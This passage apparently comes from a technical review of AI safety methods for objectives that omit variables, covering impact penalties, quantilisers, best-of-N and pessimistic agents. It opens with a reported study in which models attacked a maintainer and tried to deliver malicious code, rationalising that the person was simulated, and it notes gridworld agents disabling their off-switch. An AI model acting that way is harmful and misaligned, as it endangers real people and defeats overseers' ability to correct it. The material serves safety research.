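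The models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 discussed the maintainer, it often gave poor reasons for thinking that the person was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training that favours finishing tasks contributed to it, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm this.

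Eight models also went through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six in 8 per cent or fewer. The low rates are hard to interpret because newer Anthropic models more often suspected an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain because the model wrote in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. All the evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, which reward attacking, so the gap between models' answers and their actions may be smaller in ordinary office work.

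The results suggest using a model's knowledge in a separate step. A designer could have a second copy of the model, with no task to finish, judge each risky action and block those it calls harmful. But the model's answers were also unreliable. Mythos 5 needed several pieces of evidence before it usually answered correctly, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on. A reviewer that examines the evidence afresh might do better than one that reads the working model's account of it.

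### Which omissions each source can reach

The four sources differ mainly in how well they reveal variables that designers overlook, as opposed to variables that designers knowingly leave out or have no concept for.

| Source | Known but left out | Overlooked by designers | No concept yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the world | If neglect would leave a trace | If the system represents the feature | No |
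| Corrections | If people can demonstrate it | If someone notices in time and the system can sense it | No |
| Questions | If the system represents it | Only by luck, as with the cat and the door | No |
| General knowledge | Yes, but without an exact measure | If someone has written about it | No |

Some of the sources can help with variables that designers know about but can't measure well, such as passenger comfort. A smooth ride leaves no mark on the road, and people may struggle to demonstrate comfort. But passengers can answer questions about whether the car brakes too hard, and a language model can rate a description of a journey. Both give only a rough score, but that may be enough to prevent the harshest driving.

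A Korean woman was asleep when a robot vacuum cleaner caught her hair, so she could not have corrected it. The machine classed her hair as dust, so nothing would have triggered a question. General knowledge could have helped if the designers had consulted it when deciding what the machine should detect.

The state of the world can contain evidence of a concern that a profession has forgotten. The Brooklyn Bridge still had its diagonal cables when Moisseiff designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Because such cables are expensive, an engineer could have inferred that earlier designers added them out of concern about movement. But later designers considered them redundant, so this kind of evidence helps only if people ask why a feature was added.

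None of the sources would have revealed the danger of CFCs in 1928. Nobody had written about it yet, and the ozone layer was intact without anyone having protected it. Nobody would have stopped a repairer from letting the gas escape, and if the repairer had asked the owner for permission, the owner would have had no reason to refuse.

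## Penalising impact on the environment

A designer who can't name a variable can still try to protect it by telling the system to change as little as possible while doing its task. An impact penalty is a term subtracted from the reward in proportion to how much the system changes its surroundings or what can still be achieved in them.

In an ideal case, penalising impact fully protects the attributes that the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell return to their model of attributes that compete for a shared budget, and suppose that the system can hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. They also suppose that the proxy scores the listed attributes as the true objective would with the omitted ones at those values. By their Proposition 2, the proxy then equals true utility in every state the system reaches, so any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. The proof is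 a single substitution, because the two functions can differ only when an omitted attribute changes.

This guarantee against losses can also prevent gains. The recommender system in the earlier example started with revenue and engagement at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7. Diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units of budget, and the other 2 are already split optimally between revenue and engagement. If diversity and well-being can't change, the system can't increase utility, although changing all four could raise it from 16 to 20.

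Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get round this by also letting the designer revise the proxy. In each round, the designer lists the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the system trades one against the other while the rest stay fixed. Their Proposition 5 shows that this process converges to the best feasible state. For example:

| Round | Listed attributes | Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Utility |
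|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 1, 3, 9, 3 | 16 |
| 1 | Revenue and diversity | 6.4, 3, 6.4, 3 | 18.8 |
| 2 | Revenue and engagement | 5, 5, 6.4, 3 | 19.4 |
| 3 | Diversity and well-being | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

From the same start, revising a one-attribute proxy without fixing the other attributes could stall at 16.5.

Real systems can only approximate the ideal case. To hold an omitted attribute constant, a system has to identify it, but nobody has listed it. The system can't hold everything constant either, because, as *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) points out, any action, or even inaction, alters the whole physical future in some way. Designers therefore need a measure that ignores the positions of atoms but registers a broken vase.

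### Baseline, deviation and weight

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate the choices that go into such a measure. At each step, the system receives

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state or course of events against which the designer measures impact. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the current state and the baseline, and the weight β sets how much that distance matters compared with the task.

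A penalty is more flexible than a constraint. A rule against irreversible changes would stop a robot from making an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. With a penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. This works only if the harmful shortcut adds little reward, because otherwise a penalty that permits the omelette might also permit breaking the vase.

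### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline for measuring impact is the starting state, but the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the system. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The robot has to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast with or without touching the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, the restaurant can't return to its starting state, so a robot with this baseline can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

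The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to intervene. But this baseline can give the robot an incentive to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. In another test, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the robot earns 50 points for moving it to safety. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. If the penalty is 3 points a step and 18 steps remain, the robot can avoid most of the 54-point penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

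*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot incurs a single penalty when it moves the vase. After that, the baseline includes the safe vase, so putting it back would incur a new penalty.

A plain stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the robot did nothing, so the robot is never penalised for the damage. The usual remedy is to simulate what would happen if the robot took the action and then did nothing, and compare that with what would happen if it did nothing instead of taking the action. The penalty for dropping the vase then includes the predicted breakage.

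But this remedy can remove an agent's reason to prevent harm that its own earlier action would cause. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the default outcome is a broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. With the inaction baseline, the robot would have a reason to close it.

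Undoing an effect is therefore harmful when the effect is the vase's rescue and helpful when it is the open door. Neither baseline distinguishes the two cases, because they differ in whether people wanted the effect, and a baseline contains no information about that.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash and spill the passenger's coffee anyway, so a stepwise penalty would not discourage a self-driving car from spilling it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better default, but a designer would have to find a suitable default for each task.

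### How the measures developed

Armstrong and Levinstein give the system the objective

U = u − μR

where u is the task, R is the penalty and μ is the weight. They put an upper limit on u, so that the system can't accept an enormous penalty in return for an enormous gain. Their baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the system on. To make this a real possibility, they imagine that the start signal has a tiny chance of failing.

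One of their proposals describes the world using millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty R is the largest change that switching the system on makes to the probability of any one combination of their values. The variables don't have to matter in themselves, as long as there are so many that a system could not take over the world without disturbing some of them.

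Taken literally, the formula can miss large changes. With billions of variables, every exact combination is extremely improbable, so a system could shift the world from one vast group of combinations to another while barely changing the probability of any single one. R would then stay close to zero. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the maximum. They also propose checking whether switching the system on changes the expected score of any utility function in a large set. Later researchers adopted a similar approach.

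Krakovna and colleagues measure what the system can still bring about. If reaching state y from state x takes n steps, its reachability is γⁿ, where γ is a number no greater than 1, and it is zero if y is out of reach. An obvious penalty is the loss of reachability of the baseline state. But this penalty is already at its maximum after one irreversible change, so a robot that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for free. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all states:

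d = average over all states y of max(reachability of y from the baseline − reachability of y from the current state, 0)

If we ignore the robot's position and the number of steps, a room with two vases has four possible states, depending on which vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. Each further breakage adds only half as much as the last, so in a room with a hundred vases, the tenth breakage would add about 0.001.

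Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which the system never has to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the system could earn on auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then did its best. The system receives

R(s, a) − λ × [Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|] / [Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)]

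The numerator adds up how much the action changes the system's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. The denominator, called the scale, keeps the result from depending on the units of the rewards. λ is the weight.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose the designers are about to switch a robot off. If the robot does nothing, it will lose the ability to achieve almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the robot from disabling the switch to preserve that ability. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, disabling the switch incurs a large penalty.

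In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derive a similar measure by supposing that the system may later get another task in the same place. They add a reward for being able to complete future tasks, where each task is to reach some state and contributes γⁿ if that state is n steps from the current one. This reward alone encourages interference, since a future task might involve the sushi. They therefore also consider the number of steps, n′, that the task would take if the system had followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The task then contributes γ raised to the larger of n and n′. If the customer would have eaten the sushi under the baseline policy, n′ is infinite and the contribution is zero, so the system gains nothing by saving the dish.

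They define a system as having an interference incentive if, with no task to do, it would score higher by departing from the baseline policy. They prove that their method creates no such incentive when every action has a predictable result. In that setting, it gives the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

### One penalty worked out by hand

The office robot is halfway between a desk and a door, three steps from each, and the vase is on the next square towards the door. Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards. The first gives a point for every step in which the vase is standing, the second for every step in which the robot is at the door, and the third for every step in which it is at the desk. Each step of delay reduces a point's value by 1 per cent. Receiving a point on every step from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and receiving a point on every step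 starting three steps later is worth 100 × 0.99³ = 97.0.

| Auxiliary reward | Do nothing | Walk into the vase | Step to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase standing | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Robot at the door | 97.0 | 98.0 | 96.1 |
| Robot at the desk | 97.0 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 102 | 1.9 |
| Total change divided by the scale (294) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.007 |

The penalty for walking into the vase is about 50 times the penalty for stepping aside. Both actions move the robot, which it can undo by walking back, but walking into the vase also breaks it, and the robot can't mend it.

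The first auxiliary reward mentions the vase, which simplifies the arithmetic but defeats the purpose. The more interesting question is whether rewards chosen without considering vases have the same effect.

### Tests in small gridworlds

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested this in five gridworlds with 30 auxiliary rewards, each of which assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. In the first world, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it will stay. In the others, the robot can bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. The robot's reward had no term for any of these side effects.

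| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
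| Attainable utility, penalising losses only | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

The random rewards worked, and five were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues infer that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. A crate stuck in a corner makes many states unreachable, so it lowers the best achievable score on most random rewards. They think relative reachability did worse because of its baseline and because it ignores gains in reachability, and they expect it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains.

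The full method also needed a perfect model of the world, which it used to look nine steps ahead. A version that learned only from experience disabled the off-switch because it compared outcomes one step ahead and so missed the delayed shutdown.

In Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments, the agent left the off-switch alone under every penalty with a starting-state baseline, but that baseline fails in the table above. The penalty's weight may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights up to 300 and kept the best. Turner and colleagues report that with their starting-state version, the agent also leaves the switch alone when the weight, λ, is greater than 1.

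The future-task method avoided all side effects and interference when computed exactly. On a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact version ran out of memory. With a neural network approximating the method, the robot caused an average of 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 without the extra reward. In the sushi restaurant, the robot using the approximation interfered 0.64 times per run without a baseline policy and 0.05 times with one. The tests didn't include the rescued vase on the conveyor belt. Relative reachability with the same baseline had failed that test in some versions, so the future-task method might fail it too.

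These worlds help expose bad incentives, but they are weak evidence that a penalty will work elsewhere. Researchers designed most of them around failures they had already thought of, and each has at most a few possible side effects. Krakovna and colleagues call avoiding these failures a bare minimum.

### Tests in SafeLife

SafeLife is a much harder setting, with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses SafeLife to test an agent that earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Its reward does not depend on the patterns of green cells around it. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where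 they would have been without the agent.

An agent could not learn from random numbers assigned to billions of states, so the researchers generated the auxiliary reward differently. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could obtain from each situation. The agent then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, while the weight on the penalty rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. Two of the four tasks used a slightly different schedule.

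| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28 per cent | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75 per cent | About the same |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63 per cent | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39 per cent | 111 per cent |

Surprisingly, the penalty sometimes increased the task reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that it happened to guide learning in a helpful direction. An optimal agent could not gain this way, but these agents were still far from optimal.

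A simpler penalty on any change from the starting grid caused fewer side effects than this method in two of the tasks, but the agent consistently earned less reward. In the task with random yellow cells, where the grid changes by itself, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. This fits the objection to starting-state baselines.

The auxiliary reward was random in that nobody chose what it should measure, but the network had learned to summarise what varies in SafeLife, much of which is living patterns. When the researchers instead used an arbitrary weighted sum of the pixels, side effects fell by 48 per cent in the task with yellow cells but hardly at all in the others. Learning what varies therefore seems to have contributed to the result.

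Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. They tested the agents mainly in the eight grids used for training, but the penalty also reduced side effects in a separate trial that used a new grid every time. The results are encouraging for a method that was given no information about green cells, but the agents still disturbed many of them.

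### When the system learns the true objective later

The intuition behind these methods is that a system that keeps its options open can still do the right thing once somebody corrects its objective. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) turns this into a precise problem. A person knows the true objective, while the system knows only how probable each possible objective is. At some later step, the person reveals the true objective, and the system pursues it from then on. The problem is to decide how the system should act until that step.

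Their Theorem 2.7 splits the answer into two parts. One is the reward that the system collects while it waits, averaged over the possible objectives. The other is how well it will be able to achieve the true objective when it learns what that is. If the chance of learning it is the same at every step, p, then Theorem 2.9 shows that the system should act as if each state had the reward

(1 − p) × (average reward in the state) + p × (average value achievable from the state)

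If p is close to zero, a correction will probably come too late to matter, and the system does best by pursuing the average of the possible objectives. As p rises, keeping options open becomes more important.

Proposition 3.3 rewrites this as an impact penalty with a weight of p/(1 − p), which is 0.11 if p is 10 per cent and 1 if p is 50 per cent. The penalty is the fall in average achievable value compared with a baseline policy. But the baseline term is the same whatever the system does, so it does not affect which policy is best. The formalisation therefore explains why a system should preserve options, but not why it should leave the sushi on the belt, since taking it may be the best policy if some of the possible objectives involve sushi. Turner and colleagues accept that the choice of baseline "remains more of an art than a science".

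They also warn that a system that maximises its own options might resist correction. Their model can't represent this, because the person in it always succeeds in revealing the objective.

The researchers then tested attainable utility preservation by revealing one of 1,000 random objectives after ten steps. In the crate world, the method beat an agent without a penalty on 78 per cent of the objectives. In the world with the pacing person, it did so on only 49 per cent, though its average score was slightly higher. It did far better in both worlds when the objective penalised the side effect, and only slightly worse when the objective rewarded it. The method therefore kept the important options open, but it made almost no difference on a typical random objective in the second world.

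### Which unlisted variables a penalty covers

A penalty on lost options can register a harm that nobody named, but only if the harm changes at least one of the options the penalty measures and the system can predict that change. The crate, the pacing person and many of the green cells met both conditions. The gridworlds' designers had included the crate and the person in the description of each state, but nobody had to tell the robot that a crate in a corner was bad.

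Designers can make the penalty cover more side effects by choosing varied auxiliary goals. In their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues suggest training a factory robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. When the robot gets a more ambitious job, a penalty based on what it learned from all three tasks will discourage it from breaking vases, making messes or damaging equipment. The penalty may also protect things the designers never considered, because cleaning depends on many features of a room.

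A penalty based on changes in later options would not count harms that leave those options unchanged. If a self-driving car brakes too hard, for example, its passengers are uncomfortable, but the car can make the next journey just as well.

The robot vacuum cleaner that classified a sleeping woman's hair as dust shows how the second condition can fail. A model that contained only a floor and some dust would have predicted ordinary cleaning, so any penalty calculated from that model would have been no higher than for ordinary cleaning.

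CFCs are an even harder case. A measure based on all physical states would register a CFC leak but treat it like a leak of any harmless gas, which is Fodor's fridgeon problem again. A measure based on what people could still do would require predicting ozone loss, which no model built in 1928 could have done.

Refrigerators also did little damage individually. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that many low-impact AI systems could likewise have a large impact together. They suggest making each system indifferent to whether the others exist, but describe this as a patch for one problem. They add that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of more objections, which may be before it is safe.

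If an impact penalty covers billions of variables, a system that tried to seize control of the world would probably disturb some of them, even if nobody had foreseen its plan. Impact penalties are therefore most promising against large, disruptive changes, and least reliable against harms that are narrow, slow or missing from the system's model.

### Setting the weight

Even with a good measure of impact, the penalty needs a suitable weight. If the weight is too low, the system causes harm despite the penalty, and if it is too high, the system does nothing. In SafeLife, raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

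An obvious way to set the penalty's weight is to start very high and lower it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the first useful behaviour might already be dangerous. A designer could lower the weight a million times while the system does nothing, and the next reduction could lead it to cause harm.

This could happen with the office robot. Its direct route takes six steps, breaks the vase and scores 4 points, while the detour takes eight steps and scores 2. Suppose it can also stay put and score nothing. If every other step adds about 0.007λ to the penalties worked out above, the total penalty is 0.38λ for the direct route and 0.05λ for the detour. The robot then takes the detour if λ is between about 6 and 38.

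Now suppose that each step of delay reduces the auxiliary rewards by 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Distance matters more, so an ordinary step incurs a penalty of about 0.06, and the total penalties rise to roughly 0.8λ for the direct route and 0.5λ for the detour. The robot breaks the vase at any λ up to about 5 and stays put at any higher value, so no λ makes it take the detour. Turner and colleagues likewise found in their gridworlds that heavy discounting penalised movement itself, and they got their best results in the crate world with a reduction of only 0.4 per cent per step.

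Their scaling does give an upper limit for λ. Reaching the goal in those worlds earns 1 point and ends the run, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty for finishing is therefore λ, so the robot never finishes if λ is greater than 1. A designer can start at 1 and lower λ, but the limit doesn't show at what value the harm begins.

Researchers often choose a good weight for the impact penalty by using information that a real designer would lack. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights and kept the one that scored highest on the true objective, which counts side effects. A designer who could calculate that score would have little need for an impact penalty. In their work on future tasks, they instead chose the highest weight at which the robot could still complete its current task, or nearly complete it in the approximate version of the method.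 A designer could apply this rule without knowing what the objective had left out, although it doesn't guarantee that the weight is high enough.

A single weight discourages beneficial changes as much as harmful ones. Designers usually know more about the changes they want than the ones they don't, so Armstrong and Levinstein propose exempting the wanted changes from the penalty. In one of their examples, people need to aim a laser at an asteroid that is heading for Earth. A low-impact system would not help, because saving the planet is a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore use two systems, one for each coordinate, and design each so that its objective counts only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser is expected to miss, so each system can give the correct coordinate with little expected impact. People can then use both coordinates to deflect the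 asteroid. The scheme fails if either system can detect that the other is running.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply a similar penalty to language-model agents and adjust its weight based on observed losses. This adjustment works only for harms that someone has already decided to measure.

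## Acting conservatively under an incomplete objective

Impact penalties require a measure of the system's effects. Designers don't need this measure if they instead limit how far the system departs from behaviour they already know to be tolerable. A system that acts conservatively in this way chooses actions that are familiar or safe under many possible objectives, and usually earns less proxy reward as a result.

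The approach works because existing behaviour reflects many variables that nobody has written down. Someone vacuuming a room where a guest is asleep on the floor will steer round the guest's hair, even if their instructions don't mention it. A system that copies such people can protect the guest without having a term for hair in its objective. A reference policy is a trusted way of behaving, often human behaviour, that a system stays close to.

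### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in AI safety, proposed a simple way to combine a reference policy with a proxy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. The designer picks a fraction q, such as 1 per cent, and the system, called a quantiliser, then does three things:

1. It considers the actions that the reference policy might take, weighted by how likely each one is.
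2. It ranks them by expected proxy reward.
3. It chooses at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative weights.

With q at 100 per cent, the quantiliser imitates the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action the reference policy could take.

The earlier system generates 3 million random plans, of which one in a million is harmful but scores extremely well. If it carries out the highest-scoring plan, it does harm 95 per cent of the time. A quantiliser that uses the same random plans as its reference policy, with q at 1 per cent, would choose a harmful plan only once in 10,000 decisions, because harmful plans make up a millionth of all plans and therefore a ten-thousandth of the top 1 per cent.

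The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let γ(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a, and P(a) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does to unlisted variables, which can be zero but not negative. Then

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

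The expected unlisted harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the reference policy. At q = 10 per cent the factor is 10, and at 1 per cent it is 100. The bound holds for every possible c, so the designer doesn't need to know what the unlisted variables are. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment, describes the appeal as letting the designer trust a class of actions without trusting any individual action in it.

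No method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy reward than a quantiliser. If a method gave some action a probability above γ(a)/q, a harm that resulted only from that action would break the bound. A quantiliser maximises expected proxy reward within this limit by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows.

Designers could instead ask a system for a result that is good enough. But the system might get that result by building a second system that maximises the proxy. A quantiliser is unlikely to build one if the reference policy rarely would.

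### When the bound is too weak

The bound is useful only if the reference policy's expected harm is small compared with q. If the reference policy does something harmful in 2 per cent of cases and q is 1 per cent, a quantiliser may do it every time.

Designers can't always solve this by raising q, because a high q also limits how much the system improves on the reference policy. Suppose an excellent plan has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy. To choose it at least half the time, the quantiliser needs a q of at most two in a million. But the bound then allows the quantiliser to choose an equally rare harmful plan half the time. Quantilising therefore works best when good ideas are much more common in the reference policy than harmful tricks. In MIRI's example, a system for curing cancer would be unlikely to reduce cancer by making people die of something else first, but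 it would be just as unlikely to find a cure that no human researcher would think of.

The bound also assumes that unlisted variables can only make an action worse than its proxy score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when they can also make it better. Suppose 90 per cent of the reference policy's actions gain 1 point from unlisted variables and the other 10 per cent lose 9. These average to zero, so the reference policy seems harmless. If the harmful actions score highest on the proxy, a quantiliser with q at 10 per cent will choose only those and lose 9 points every time.

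Carey proves that when unlisted benefits and losses are both unlimited, a quantiliser has no guarantee, and only plain imitation has one. If losses are limited but benefits are not, a quantiliser has a guarantee, but either imitation or full optimisation has a better one.

Carey also tested quantilisers that learned from human demonstrations on three tasks with faulty proxies:

- In a driving task, a car must get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. An optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.
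- In a hopping task, a simulated leg must move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. An optimiser leaned over and fell.
- In a pinball game, the designer wants a high score without a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers, but the proxy counts only the score. An optimiser used the trick.

The quantilisers got better true results than the optimisers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of people, a quantiliser with q at 1 per cent did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those was pinball, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee, so theory had favoured quantilisers there. Carey points out that the trained systems only approximated true quantilisers and had only samples from the reference policy.

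### Choosing the best of several attempts

Best-of-N, a common technique with language models, is closely related to quantilising. The model writes N responses, a proxy scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Any response becomes at most N times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one, so best-of-100 has the same worst-case bound as a quantiliser with q = 1 per cent.

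*Whether or Where?* (2026) examines whether the true value of best-of-N eventually falls as N grows, and if so, where and how fast. It relies on a standard formula. Let u be a response's rank on the proxy, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let Q(u) be the average true value of responses with that rank. The expected true value of best-of-N is then

V = ∫ Q(u) × N × uᴺ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

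The factor N × uᴺ⁻¹ gives more weight to the top ranks as N grows. Suppose true value equals proxy rank for the bottom 99 per cent of responses, but the top 1 per cent exploit a flaw in the proxy and are worthless. The expected true value is 0.49 with one response, 0.81 with ten, 0.36 with a hundred and nearly zero with a thousand. A designer who tested only up to N = 10 would see improvement. Whether the value falls depends entirely on the top ranks, and a small test has few examples from them.

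### Many small departures

The quantiliser's bound covers a single decision, but most systems make many. Suppose a system writes a message one word at a time and quantilises each word with q set to 10 per cent. Each word is at most ten times as likely as under the reference policy, but a particular 30-word message could be 10³⁰ times as likely. Limiting each word therefore gives almost no protection against a message that contains instructions for sabotage.

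The system could quantilise over whole messages instead, which restores the factor of ten. But it would then have to rank complete messages, or complete courses of action if it works for months. This is much harder, and the most useful plans are likely to be extremely rare under the reference policy.

Another option is to assume that the harm from each decision doesn't depend on the others. The harms then add up, and the total is at most 1/q times the reference policy's total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilising to problems in which each action affects the next situation. It also gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that might scratch a different floor each day. It fails for the 30-word message because no word does any harm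 alone.

### Pessimistic agents

A system can also be conservative about its beliefs. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) has a large set of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any series of actions. It assigns each model a probability and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Before acting, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models.

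Suppose the agent gives 90 per cent probability to a model in which a new shortcut earns 0.9, and 7 per cent to one in which the shortcut earns 0.1. The usual route earns 0.6 in both. With β at 80 per cent, the agent considers only the first model and takes the shortcut. With β at 95 per cent, it considers both, so the shortcut's worst case is 0.1 and the agent takes the usual route.

An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly picks one plausible model of the world and one plausible model of the mentor, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If the estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

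Cohen and Hutter's main safety result, Theorem 11, concerns events that have never happened before. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true model of the world. The proof uses a twin of that model, which makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. The number c is the twin's initial probability divided by w. Until E happens, the two models predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the twin among the models it considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

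The theorem is unusually relevant to variables for which no concept exists yet, because nobody has to describe E or even recognise it when it happens. In 1931, releasing enough CFCs in total to harm the ozone layer was an unprecedented event that nobody could have identified as harmful. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not have crossed that threshold by its own choice, but it would have been equally reluctant to cross thousands of harmless ones. A mentor from 1931 would have seen no reason to stop at the harmful one, and once the mentor had crossed it, the theorem would no longer apply.

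The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 1 per cent and c is 0.1 per cent, β must be 0.9999999 to keep the probability of causing E below 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by letting the mentor act for a long time first, but this doesn't raise c, because the twin stays just as plausible relative to the truth. If every extra bit in a model's description halves its initial probability, and describing E takes 100 bits, then c is less than one in 10³⁰. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid E would also have to avoid almost every simpler kind of new event. Cohen and Hutter mention that in earlier experiments by Gaskett, planning for the worst conceivable outcome did more harm than good.

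They also prove that, despite its pessimism, the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's in the long run (Corollary 6), and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero (Corollary 7). The agent can even outperform the mentor, as in an example where the mentor flips a fair coin at each step and heads earns twice as much as tails. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

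These results assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are both among the models the agent considers, that the rewards it receives stay above some positive minimum, and that it has models complex enough to detect E. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no estimate of how long the agent takes to match the mentor. Cohen and Hutter explain that firm limits on losses are impossible in environments this general, because some mistakes can't be undone. They give no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind. The calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models, so the theorems show what pessimism could achieve in principle.

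### Inverse reward design

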